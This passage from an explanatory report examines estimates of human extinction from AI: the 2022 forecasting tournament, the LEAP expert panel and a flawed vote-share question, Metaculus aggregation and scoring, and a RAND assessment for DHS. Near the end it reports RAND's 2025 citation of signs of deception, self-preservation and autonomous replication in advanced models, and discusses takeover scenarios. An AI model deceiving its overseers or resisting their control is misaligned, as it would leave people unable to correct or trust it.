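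Rewarding forecasters for predicting another team's forecasts is meant to encourage them to look for the truth. If you can't see the other team's forecasts or talk to its members, but you know they are carefully trying to get the answer right, your best guess at their answer is your own best guess at the truth. They are in the same position when they try to predict you. If everyone behaves this way, nobody can earn more by doing something else, which game theorists call an equilibrium.

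The method also has equilibria in which forecasters collect the full reward without trying to be accurate. The two teams could secretly agree to answer 10% to everything, or everyone could pick an obvious round number. Karger and colleagues therefore want ground rules that make collusion and lazy guessing impractical. They describe the method as a silver standard, to be used cautiously when the gold standard of checking forecasts against events isn't available.

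Some evidence suggests that paying people to predict superforecasters' answers works on ordinary questions. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about an experiment in which 1,500 members of the public answered short-range questions. A third had no financial incentive, a third earned money for being close to the truth, and a third earned money for being close to what superforecasters would say. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the unpaid group.

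This result depends on using superforecasters as the target. They are known to be good at short-range questions, so someone who predicts their answers well will usually be close to the truth. Karger gives the opposite case, in which people who had to predict what a random passer-by in New York thinks about a complicated subject might sensibly say 50%, whatever they believed themselves. Nobody knows whether superforecasters are a good target for questions about AI extinction.

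Reciprocal scoring rewards participants for predicting a group's shared opinion, even when that opinion is wrong. For example, a participant might put the risk at 10% because of an argument she thinks the others have missed, but expect the superforecasters' median to be 0.5%. To earn the bonus she must answer 0.5%, whether or not her argument is sound.

The tournament's organisers reduced this problem by asking for three numbers on each long-range risk: the participant's own belief, a prediction of what superforecasters would say, and a prediction of what experts would say. They paid only for the two predictions. The participant in the example could write 10% as her own view and 0.5% as her prediction. The 3% and the 0.38% are medians of participants' own beliefs, so calling them incentivised forecasts is misleading.

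According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the people who best predicted others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal article on the tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) also report that the people most convinced of AI risk overestimated others' long-range forecasts of it.

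People who gave low estimates of the risk were better at predicting the superforecasters' views, but this is weak evidence about AI. People often assume that others think roughly as they do, and anyone who assumes this will predict a group well if their own view is close to its median. The superforecasters' median was very low, so people with low estimates would have predicted it well even if the true risk were 20%. The pattern does show that the most worried people misjudged opinion, which is a reason to wonder about their judgment in general.

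### What the two groups forecast

| Event | By | AI experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% | 35 |
| The same | 2050 | 5% | 0.73% | 7 |
| The same | 2100 | 12% | 2.13% | 6 |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |

*Medians of the final forecasts, October 2022.*

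The expert column includes only the AI specialists' forecasts, so it is based on far fewer than 80 people. The superforecasters put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.0001%, or one in a million, which shows that they were willing to give very small numbers. Both groups placed more than half of the century's risk of AI catastrophe after 2050.

Dividing each group's median probability of extinction from AI by its median probability of an AI catastrophe gives a rough estimate of how likely the group thought such a catastrophe was to cause extinction. The estimate is rough because the median forecaster on one question may not be the median forecaster on the other. It is 25% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters, so the two groups seem not to have disagreed much about this step. Most of the gap between their extinction forecasts comes from their disagreement about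 whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity in the first place.

Another number from the tournament, 6%, is easy to misread. It was the median probability that all the experts together gave to human extinction by 2100 from *any* cause; the superforecasters gave 1%. For catastrophe from any cause, the corresponding figures were 20% and 9%. Even Karger, at one point in his interview, cites 6% and 1% as the figures for AI. The AI experts' median for extinction from AI was also 6% in the first stage, before any debate.

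Experts and superforecasters gave practically the same probability, about 0.004%, for extinction from natural causes such as asteroid impacts, where they had a long geological record to work from. This suggests that experts are not simply more pessimistic or worse with small probabilities. On nuclear war, which has no such record, experts on the subject put extinction by 2100 at about 0.5% and superforecasters at 0.07%, a gap almost as large in relative terms as the one on AI.

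The superforecasters expected advanced AI this century. Their median date was 2060, and the experts' was 2046, for a question that defined advanced AI by a long list of abilities. After the tournament, the organisers asked the superforecasters to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. Their median for AI extinction by 2100 was then 1%, according to the report passage in Astral Codex Ten, a third of the experts' estimate without that assumption. The groups differed much more on AI's economic effects. The experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

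According to the research team's summary of the written debates, the worried participants expected AI to keep improving fast, doubted that developers could make very capable systems share human values, and thought people would deploy such systems anyway. The less worried expected progress to slow, for example because of regulation or a shortage of data, and trusted people to solve the technical problem or refuse to use clearly dangerous systems. Much of this disagreement is about how human institutions react to danger, where AI specialists have no obvious advantage. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated progress on three benchmarks, the superforecasters by more, which is evidence against dismissing AI progress as hype.

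Karger advises anyone who needs a single number to run the calculation once with each group's figure. Clancy had to do this in his study of whether faster science is worth the risks it creates, and his answer depended heavily on which group's figure he used. The disagreement doesn't matter for a conclusion that holds at both 0.38% and 3%, but a careful reader should not be confident in a conclusion that holds at only one of them.

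### How far the debate moved people

Between the first and last stages, the AI experts' median for AI extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap between the medians more than halved in percentage points, from 5.5 to about 2.6, but the ratio between them fell only from 12 to about 8.

Karger counts this as some convergence but puts little weight on it. The change is statistically significant only if you treat the forecasts as independent of one another, which is doubtful for people who have spent months debating in teams. News during those months may also have reassured the experts. The superforecasters started lower than the experts and moved further down, away from them. The experts' arguments may have persuaded some superforecasters, but they did not raise the group's median.

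The Forecasting Research Institute reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. In May 2023, after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it asked a few of the forecasters whether they wanted to revise their answers, and most did not.

Many participants say the tournament involved little serious argument, so its results don't show that months of serious argument can't change people's minds. McCluskey thought the organisers should have concentrated the debate on a few central questions, such as how suddenly AI might pass from human to superhuman ability, instead of spreading it over 59. Others complained that they were writing to a dozen or so mostly anonymous usernames and often waited more than a week for a reply, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning. One person spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics. According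 to a reader of the report, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

Some of the answers were careless too. One participant recalled forecasters who rated an event more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible, and one who estimated that fewer than 100 people will ever live in the future. Another participant said that only about a third of their team joined the discussion, and that one member believed humanity can't die out unless God decides so.

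A few absurd answers have little effect on a median, but widespread low effort is more serious because it removes the main reason to prefer a tournament to a survey. Participants' accounts vary, though, and one said that most of the best discussions came in the later stages, after some of the critics had probably stopped paying attention.

Some people also complained about anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. The background material for the AI questions listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%. One critic of the results suspected that this had pulled the experts up towards 5%. A participant who put the probability of extinction from AI at 22% suspected that anchoring had held estimates down. He thought colleagues had treated the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 10%, which the material mentioned, as the extreme position and hesitated to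 go above it.

Both effects are possible, and they would work in opposite directions. The experts' first median of 6% is suspiciously close to the published figures, but many of them moved in the same circles as the people who had published those figures and may already have agreed with them. The superforecasters saw the same list and ended below 0.5%, so it can't have influenced them much. Some openly rejected it in the debates. Karger remembers experts citing Ord's book as the reason for a number, and superforecasters replying that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence.

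The question format may also have anchored the forecasts, and this is harder to rule out. By September 2024 nobody had tried the "1-in-X" format on the superforecasters or the experts, so we can't say how much their answers depend on having been asked for percentages. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports a study in which the Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views to learn more about the disagreement.

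### A standing panel

The tournament collected forecasts during a single period, before ChatGPT was released. Since June 2025 the Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people repeatedly and is due to continue until 2028. The Institute calls it monthly, although the ninth round of questions, or "wave", began eleven months after the launch. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and the first results.

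The panel is broader than the tournament was. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* lists 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry (20 of them at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia), 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Most of the members of the public had been especially engaged in earlier studies, and the Institute weights the public's answers to match the US population.

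In the first three waves, the panel's medians depended little on its mix of experts, even though it included many economists and policy people. The Institute compared every pair of expert groups on every question about the pace of AI progress, and 7.8% of the comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance. The individual forecasts behind each LEAP median varied widely, however, and most experts were unsure of their own answers. Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the total variation in the forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to the uncertainty that each expert expressed.

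### A vote share reported as a probability

The first wave included three scenarios for the end of 2030. In "slow progress", AI is a useful assistant that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In "rapid progress", it outperforms any human programmer, writes prize-worthy novels and finds new cures for cancer on its own. "Moderate progress" lies in between. In November 2025, the Institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress.

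The survey asked experts "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened, so their answers were not probabilities of the scenarios. Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's...*, objected that this question asks for a vote share. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win, and you can't work out the second number from the first.

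In December 2025, the blogger titotal worked through the arithmetic behind this point in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. A panelist might see a 20% chance of rapid progress, and expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. Her expected vote share for "rapid" is then 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%, or 26%. That is her best answer if the organisers penalise squared error, as they did here. If they penalised absolute error, her best answer would be 10%, the share in the more likely case, so neither rule would lead her to report the 20% she believes.

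Probably few panelists did this calculation. The scenarios ran to three and a half pages, with no reminder of the question at the end, and one superforecaster admitted misreading it. Some people probably gave their probability of rapid progress, others the probability that most of the panel would choose "rapid", and others the vote share. As titotal says, the 23% needs a permanent caveat, because nobody can tell which question the respondents thought they were answering.

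The Institute accepted the criticism of its wording. By 2 December 2025 it had corrected both the report and the announcement to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. It defended the question itself, arguing that there may be no objective fact in 2030 about which scenario came true, so the panel's verdict gives the organisers something to score forecasts against. Karger added that the report's main findings had other support, and titotal agreed that the error, in one question out of 18, did not discredit the rest.

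The argument for scoring the question this way is the same as for reciprocal scoring, and so is the problem, because people paid to predict opinion will do that rather than give their own estimates. In the 2022 tournament, the organisers also asked each participant for a personal probability, but they did not do so for this question. titotal proposes asking directly for the probability of each scenario and adding a separate question about the panel's verdict that can be scored.

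Bouchard also objected that the slow scenario already assumed a great deal of progress, including household robots that load dishwashers, and came close to AGI. A member of the Institute's team replied that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already arrived. The objection is still relevant to later waves. If experts disagree this much about how far the slow scenario is from the present, their forecasts conditional on slow progress don't all start from the same assumption.

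### Wave 9: catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines this as AI directly killing more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, which is almost the same event the tournament used. But the experts gave their probabilities under two different assumptions about AI progress up to 2030.

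| AI catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

*Median expert forecasts.*

The Institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase by 2030 is more than twelvefold. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller accidents to lead to strict rules first.

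The median probability of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 15% under rapid progress. In that scenario, the median expert attributed about two thirds of the total risk to AI, compared with about 30% under slow progress.

For superforecasters and the public, the published highlights give figures only for a much milder event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The superforecasters put the probability at 70%, the experts at 62% and the public at 35%. These figures can't stand in for the missing catastrophe figures. The superforecasters thought this event slightly more likely than the experts did, but in 2022 they had been far less worried than the AI experts about AI killing a tenth of humanity. The two results are consistent because a tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, while the milder event requires as few as 50 deaths.

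The percentages in the table are conditional forecasts, so none of them is the experts' overall probability of an AI catastrophe. To get an overall figure, a forecaster has to weight the risk in each scenario by the chance of that scenario:

P(catastrophe) = P(slow) × 2% + P(moderate) × *m* + P(rapid) × 10%

Here *m* is the risk by 2100 under moderate progress. Suppose a forecaster accepts the 2% and the 10%, sets *m* at 5%, and gives the three scenarios probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%. The overall risk is 0.6% + 2% + 3%, or 5.6%. With probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, it falls to 3.7%. As long as *m* lies between 2% and 10%, the overall risk does too, and its position in that range depends on how fast the forecaster expects AI to progress.

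The first wave's figures, 28% for the slow scenario and 23% for the rapid one, are predicted vote shares, so using them as weights would repeat the error that Bouchard and titotal found. They also date from 2025. Wave 8, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers, is more useful because panelists forecast when the rapid scenario would arrive. Even with good weights, multiplying one group median by another gives only an approximation, because the experts who expect rapid progress may also be the ones who think it especially dangerous. A better method is to multiply each expert's own figures and then take the median of the results.

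The scenarios also describe the world only up to the end of 2030. If AI progress is slow until then, very powerful AI could still arrive in 2045. The 2% has to include that possibility, so it is not the risk in a world where AI remains only an assistant.

The Wave 9 figures are close to those from the tournament. The rapid column has 5% for 2050 and 10% for 2100, where the AI experts of 2022 had 5% and 12%. The slow column has 1% and 2%, where the superforecasters had 0.73% and 2.13%. Since the overall probability lies between the columns, the typical LEAP expert is probably less worried than the typical AI expert in the tournament was. The tournament's experts were specialists in AI, and many experts had ties to effective altruism, while LEAP's include dozens of economists and more than a hundred policy specialists. The difference may therefore come entirely from who was asked, and it doesn't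 show that experts have become less worried since 2022.

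## Reading Metaculus forecasts

Unlike the people in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament and panel, the forecasters on Metaculus are not selected, and most are unpaid. The site calls its running aggregate of their answers the community prediction. Articles that cite Metaculus on extinction usually give this aggregate as it stood on the day the writer looked, so the figure should be given with its date.

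### How the community prediction works

Metaculus takes the latest forecast from each user, numbers these forecasts from oldest to newest, and gives newer ones more weight. The weight of forecast number *n* is proportional to e^√n, where e is about 2.718. On a yes-or-no question, the community prediction is the weighted median, with half the total weight on either side.

This formula gives much more weight to the most recent forecasts. The newest 28 carry about half the weight on a question with 468 current forecasts, as do the newest eight on a question with 44. Metaculus's rule of thumb is that a substantial change in the combined forecast takes new or updated forecasts from roughly the square root of the number of forecasters, which is about 22 people out of 468 or seven out of 44.

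The weights depend on the order of the forecasts, not their age, as a Metaculus employee explains in *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*. If nobody has made a forecast on a question for a year, the newest forecast still has the highest weight.

Users can also withdraw a forecast, which then stops counting toward the community prediction. In an example from the site's FAQ, Alex forecasts 80%, Bailey 60% and Cedar 20%, so the community prediction is 60%. When Bailey withdraws, it drops to 50%, although nobody has changed their mind. By default, the site withdraws a forecast automatically after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the user reaffirms it. A forecast on a question that runs from 2018 to 2100 can therefore count for about eight years without being reaffirmed.

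### The retired "Metaculus Prediction"

Older articles sometimes quote a different aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, which Metaculus retired in November 2024. It gave more weight to users with better track records, then extremized the result, moving it further from 50%. Metaculus measured track records with a reputation score, which started at −0.5 for each user and changed whenever a question resolved, based on the points the user had earned relative to others.

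The two aggregates could differ widely on extreme risks. *Is it so much to ask*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the Ragnarök questions implied a 12.16% chance of near-extinction from any cause by 2100 using community predictions, but 3.66% using Metaculus Predictions. Some of that difference may reflect the views of better forecasters, and some comes from extremizing, which lowers any probability below 50%. Anyone who reuses an old Metaculus figure should check which aggregate it came from.

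A Metaculus employee recalculated the community prediction using only the 5 to 30 users with the highest reputations. On questions with at least 100 forecasters, these small groups were less accurate on average than the whole crowd. The Metaculus Prediction was more accurate than either in most comparisons, perhaps because it gave more weight to forecasters with good track records but still counted the others.

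### The Ragnarök chain

The Ragnarök series has no single question on the probability of near-extinction from AI, so readers have to multiply three community predictions. These are the latest readings:

1. The population falls by at least 10% within some five-year period before 2100, from any cause: 35% (autumn 2025).
2. If such a catastrophe happens, an AI failure is the cause: 25% (June 2026).
3. If AI causes a catastrophe, the population falls by at least 95%: 30% (June 2026).

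The 35% figure is for Tamay's question, and the 25% and 30% figures come from a Metaculus listing of AI questions. Multiplying the first two gives a probability of about 9% for an AI catastrophe, and multiplying all three gives about 2.6% for near-extinction from AI.

A 95% fall from today's population would leave about 400 million people alive. On a separate Metaculus question, the community prediction in autumn 2025 was a 22% chance that humanity dies out within 20 years of falling below 400 million, if it falls that far by 2100. Multiplying 2.6% by 22% gives about a 0.6% chance of human extinction from AI.

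The individual forecasts behind these figures vary widely. In August 2025, Metaculus showed a range of 10% to 60% around the 35% forecast for a catastrophe. For the chance that AI would be the cause, it showed a median of 28% and a range of 13% to 54%. Multiplying the low ends of the two ranges gives a 1.3% chance of an AI catastrophe, and multiplying the high ends gives 32%.

### Do the forecasts contradict each other?

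The most active question on the subject, *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017), covers extinction from any cause. By autumn 2025, about 1,700 people had answered it, and the community prediction was 1%. This seems incompatible with a 2.6% chance of near-extinction from AI alone. *Is it so much to ask*, which complains that no reliable overall figure exists, made the same objection with earlier numbers, comparing a 0.3% chance of extinction with the 12.16% and 3.66% chances of near-extinction.

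The numbers are consistent because near-extinction also includes outcomes in which hundreds of millions of people survive. The chain's figure for extinction from AI is 0.6%, which leaves 0.4 percentage points of the 1% for all other causes.

The objection was stronger when the post made it. The forecasts were then 0.3% for extinction and 12.16% for near-extinction, which could both be right only if at most one near-extinction in forty ended in extinction. If the share were 22%, as in the separate question, the 12.16% would imply a 2.7% chance of extinction, nine times the direct forecast. One person could consistently have held both forecasts, but only if they were very confident that the survivors of a near-extinction would recover.

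The current agreement between the chain and the direct forecast depends on the 22%, which comes from only 44 forecasters and is not specific to AI. They may have been thinking of a pandemic or a nuclear war, after which survivors could hide and rebuild. A hostile AI that had killed 95% of humanity might hunt down the rest. If the true figure for AI is above 38%, the chain gives more than 1% for extinction from AI alone, which is higher than the direct forecast for all causes. Someone who thinks 50% is realistic for that figure has to reject at least one of the community predictions.

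The multiplication also treats answers from different crowds, read up to about nine months apart, as if one person had given them all at one time. The time gap matters little here, because using the 33% that jzima's page listed for the catastrophe question in October 2025 would lower the 2.6% only to 2.5%. The different crowds are a more serious problem, because people who forecast on AI disasters may worry about AI more than those who answer a general question about extinction. Even with a single crowd, a product of medians is only an approximation.

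The questions don't fit together exactly either. If the population reaches 10 billion, a 95% fall will leave 500 million people, so the condition in the last question won't be met. The chain also includes some extinctions after 2100, since a catastrophe in 2099 could take decades to kill everyone. These later extinctions probably make little difference. On another Metaculus question, which assumes that an AI catastrophe wipes out humanity before 2300, the median date for the last death was July 2046, and the range the site showed ended in 2084.

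### How far a thin question can move

| Date of readings | Catastrophe from any cause | AI is the cause | Population falls by 95% | Near-extinction from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 30% | 37% | 68% | 7.5% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 28% | 22% | 2.2% |
| Latest (autumn 2025 and June 2026) | 35% | 25% | 30% | 2.6% |

*Community predictions. The last column is the product of the other three.*

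Between October 2024 and August 2025, the implied risk of near-extinction from AI fell by more than two thirds, mostly because the last probability in the chain fell. Metaculus showed that probability at 68% in October 2024, with 226 forecasters, and at 57% by about December, with only four more forecasters. It was 25% in mid-2025 and 22% in August, and had risen to 30% by about September.

The aggregate could have fallen from 68% to 57% without any event that reassured people. The newest 19 or so of the 230 standing forecasts carry half the weight, so a few new forecasters, some revisions and some withdrawals could explain the drop.

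The catastrophe question had only about 370 to 410 forecasters over the same period, but its readings stayed between 30% and 35%, so a small crowd doesn't fully explain the instability. Forecasters on the near-extinction question may be divided between those who think an AI disaster would kill almost everyone and those who think it would kill far fewer. If so, few forecasts would fall in between, and a small shift in weight from one group to the other could move the median a long way.

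With the October 2024 readings and the later 22%, the chain would give a 1.7% chance of extinction from AI, which is higher than the 1% for extinction from all causes. This apparent contradiction arises with readings from some dates but not others, so anyone who quotes the chain should collect several readings and give the range.

The division among forecasters is clearer in the Metaculus question *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can match humans across most intellectual tasks. In autumn 2024, the 70 forecasters had a median of 1% and a mean of 13.2%. With half of the forecasts at or below 1%, the other half must have averaged about 25% to produce that mean. Neither figure summarizes the group's views well, and probably few forecasters would have given 13.2% as their own answer.

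### Points that nobody can collect

Metaculus rewards most forecasters with points and medals. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the points come from a logarithmic scoring rule, which is a proper rule like the Brier score. On a yes-or-no question, the "Baseline" score is 100 × (log₂ *p* + 1), where *p* is the probability the user gave to the outcome that happened. The final score is an average over the time the question was open, but the incentive is easier to see with a single forecast held for that whole time.

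Suppose a user believes there is a 10% chance of extinction. If she enters 10%, she gets about 85 points if humanity survives and −232 if it doesn't, for an expected score of 53. If she enters 0.1%, the lowest probability the site accepts, she gets 99.9 points for survival and −897 for extinction, for an expected score close to zero. But nobody would be left to lose points after an extinction, so if she cares only about points she might live to see, she does better by entering 0.1%, which gets her 99.9 points instead of 85.

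Some users have joked on the site that the best strategy for the 2100 question is therefore to enter the lowest number possible. Others have pointed out that the reward for doing so is worthless, because by 2100 nearly all of today's users will be dead and Metaculus may no longer exist. Even a slight wish to be accurate should outweigh those 15 points.

This reply works for questions that resolve in 2100, but not for those with nearer deadlines. In June 2026 the community prediction for the arrival of the first general AI system was February 2033. If that is right, the question about extinction five years after AGI will resolve in 2038, when many of its forecasters will still be alive to receive their points. The incentive may have led some of them to give lower probabilities, but the mean of 13.2% shows that it didn't determine every forecast.

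More importantly, the points for the 2100 questions don't reward careful forecasting either. A user can enter a number in seconds, has no teammates to challenge it, and isn't paid to explain it.

Users can also copy the crowd. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that a forecaster who wants a good Brier score relative to others should enter the average community forecast on a question she knows nothing about, instead of skipping it. Suppose two people forecast 20% and 60%, and a third copies their average of 40%. If the event happens, the first two have an average squared error of 0.40, and the copier has 0.36. If it doesn't, the figures are 0.20 and 0.16, so the copier beats the average either way. One of the paper's authors, a top-50 forecaster on Metaculus, thought that someone could reach the top 100 within a few months just by copying the community forecast.

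Metaculus replaced its old points system in late 2023, but users can still score well by copying the community prediction. The newer "Peer" score compares a user with everyone else on the question, and the *Scores FAQ* says the community prediction would usually get a positive score, so a user who copies it can expect much the same. The site hides the community prediction for a while after a question opens so that the first answers don't anchor later ones, but on questions open since 2017 or 2018 it has been visible for years. The 1,700 forecasts on the extinction question are therefore not independent judgments, even if nobody is copying for points.

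The 0.1% minimum also stops people from giving very small probabilities. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put extinction from AI by 2030 at one in a million, a thousand times lower than the Metaculus minimum. The minimum doesn't affect a median of 1%, but it hides the difference between a forecaster who sees a tiny risk and one who sees practically none.

### Accuracy on AI questions and at long range

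The best argument for taking Metaculus forecasts seriously is the site's public record on thousands of resolved questions. Its record on AI is weaker than its overall record. In a 2023 study of its 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI, Metaculus found a Brier score of 0.207 for the community prediction and 0.182 for the Metaculus Prediction. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

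Metaculus published the study partly to rebut a claim that its AI forecasts were "near chance". The critics relied on a score of 0.237, which covered only some of the questions. Metaculus also pointed out that 0.207 can be a respectable score on hard questions. If an event has a 30% chance of happening, a forecaster who correctly answers 30% will score 0.21 on average. In a simulation that assumed the community's probabilities were exactly right, the score was still worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

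That simulation shows that 64 questions are too few to prove whether the community is well or badly calibrated. *Metaculus predictions are much better than low information* makes a more informative comparison, between the community prediction and a simple rule based only on how often earlier questions in the same category resolved "yes". Across all subjects, the community scored 0.127 and the rule 0.247, where lower is better. On AI, the community scored 0.210 and the rule 0.248, so its advantage over the rule was only about a third as large as on questions in general.

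These scores average over the whole time a question was open, including the final weeks, when the answer may be fairly obvious. Scores for forecasts made long before the outcome are a better guide to how accurate the site might be on extinction.

| Time before resolution | Questions | Community prediction | Metaculus Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects, 1 year | 334 | 0.145 | 0.111 |
| All subjects, 3 years | 57 | 0.133 | 0.104 |
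| All subjects, 5 years | 8 | 0.278 | 0.182 |
| AI, 6 months | 21 | 0.240 | 0.119 |
| AI, 1 year | 13 | 0.254 | 0.107 |

*Brier scores as of 2023.*

A year before resolution, the community prediction on AI questions was no better than answering 50% every time. This is weak evidence because it comes from only thirteen questions, and the good three-year score across all subjects shows that a long lead time alone doesn't make forecasts inaccurate. But only eight questions on any subject had a forecast from five years before resolution. On those, the community did worse than answering 50% every time, and there is no track record at all for forecasts made 75 years ahead.

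The Metaculus Prediction, which Metaculus has retired, did much better on AI questions than the community prediction, which it kept, and also gave much lower probabilities of near-extinction. This is some reason, though not a strong one, to suspect that the community predictions in the Ragnarök chain are too high. The Metaculus Prediction earned its record on events such as new AI models and laws, and it had an advantage wherever the crowd was too timid and extremizing corrected the error. We can't infer from its record on those questions whether the crowd is too timid or too alarmed about human extinction.

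## What government reports say about the probability

The American government reports that people usually cite don't contain a government's own estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI. This matters because people tend to be more impressed by a percentage from a "government report" than by one from a public website, since a government can question AI companies and read secret intelligence. Outside contractors wrote these reports, and mostly rated the evidence, described scenarios or repeated numbers from researcher surveys and the 2022 tournament. The best-known percentage, Gladstone AI's 4% to 20%, came from staff at AI companies.

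To show that no government has ever published its own probability, one would also have to check the International AI Safety Report of 2026, the UK's National Risk Register, the work of the UK's Government Office for Science, the House of Lords committee report of 2024 and any report from the UN's scientific panel on AI.

### The assessment that Congress ordered

In December 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. Under the US Code section *Report required*, the Secretary of Homeland Security must give Congress "expert estimates" of the total global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences. The Secretary must also give estimates for the most worrying individual threats, but only "where reasonably feasible and credible". The first report was due by December 2023, and another is due every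 ten years.

The department and FEMA, the federal disaster agency, asked for help from a research centre that the nonprofit RAND Corporation runs for the department. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers six hazards: AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. The RAND team writes in the preface that the department sponsored the research but that the results "do not necessarily reflect official DHS opinion or policy". It would therefore be wrong to call the findings the US government's view, even though the government ordered the assessment. Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, treats the assessment as the department's own and dates its publication to about the end of October 2024.

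| Hazard | What the RAND summary gives for likelihood | Chance within 30 years, if the rate is constant |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet about 3 km across | One impact in about 10 million years | 0.0003% |
| Supervolcano | One supereruption in about 15,000 years | 0.2% |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century from negligible to over 80% | No single rate |
| Climate change | Under 1% for warming of more than 4°C | No rate |
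| Pandemic | No number; human behaviour raises the likelihood | No rate |
| AI | "Deeply uncertain" | No rate |

None of these is a probability of human extinction. Geologists can estimate how often supervolcanoes erupt, for example, but the number of people an eruption would kill has to be estimated separately, and humanity could survive even a very large one.

"Deeply uncertain" is a technical term for a situation in which analysts don't know, or can't agree on, how the important causes fit together, what probabilities to give them, or how to value the outcomes. It does not mean "unlikely". Willis and colleagues similarly explain that a low confidence rating means that a finding could easily change, regardless of how probable the event is.

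The RAND team treats AI mainly as something that makes other dangers worse. A malicious person could use it to help design a pathogen, or an AI system in a critical role could pursue a badly specified goal. In one of their nuclear scenarios, a leader orders a retaliatory strike because a faulty decision-support system shows enemy missiles on their way. They consider this kind of escalation much more likely than an AI system setting off a weapon that no human meant to use.

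The chapter on AI also contains a judgment about timing that the summary table leaves out. Willis and colleagues found "no compelling evidence" that AI could take over and disempower humanity in the next 30 years, and they call the likelihood over a longer period, such as 100 years, unknowable. They also found too little evidence to conclude that AI's effects on other hazards would lead to a global catastrophe within 30 years.

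These statements are only weak evidence that the probability is low. The chapter also says that there is little empirical evidence about AI risk of any kind, and when evidence is scarce, failing to find any for a particular danger is only a weak reason to think the danger small. For the claim about takeover, the chapter cites an article on AI consciousness and a paper on whether the sudden new abilities of language models are a mirage, which is thin support for a judgment about three decades. Another passage suggests a higher risk, judging AI about as likely to cause a global environmental catastrophe as humans are, "which seems high as it is".

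Their judgment also dates from 2024, when they could describe takeover scenarios as thought exercises without an empirical basis. A different RAND team, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (July 2025), called the risk of losing control "increasingly plausible" in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, citing signs of deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication in advanced models. Their summary page does not give a probability either. They found that governments and others had no common framework for analysing such incidents and did not agree on the best warning signs.

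### Why the RAND team withheld a number

Willis and colleagues expected some readers to look for probabilities and gave two reasons for not making them central. The first is the lack of evidence. Because AI risk is entirely new and poorly understood, they doubted that even a structured procedure for collecting expert judgments would work well, and they would have had low confidence in a probability from any source.

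The second reason is that the six hazards are too different to compare usefully by a single number. One depends on orbits that astronomers can calculate, and another on decisions that developers and governments have yet to make. The team instead asked how each hazard could develop, what it would do to people, ecosystems and institutions, how good the evidence is, and what anyone could do about it. Unlike a percentage, the answers show where a chain of events could be interrupted.

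The first reason is sound, but the report applies it unevenly. It acknowledges that nobody can know the true probability of a nuclear war either, yet its summary gives the range of published estimates for it. It could also have given the range for AI, from well under 1% to 20% or more, to show readers how much the estimates differ.

The law asks for estimates of individual threats only where these are feasible and credible, which allowed the RAND report to omit a figure for AI. The law makes no such exception for the total risk over 30 years. The RAND summary gives no figure for this total, stating only that global catastrophic risk has been rising and will probably rise further in the coming decade. A credible total would have been hard to produce without a figure for AI, since the total can't be lower than the risk from any one hazard.

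The US National Intelligence Council's 2021 report *Global Trends 2040* describes existential risks as "low-probability, high-impact events", according to Willis and colleagues. The phrase covers existential risks in general, so it isn't an estimate for AI.

### Borrowed percentages

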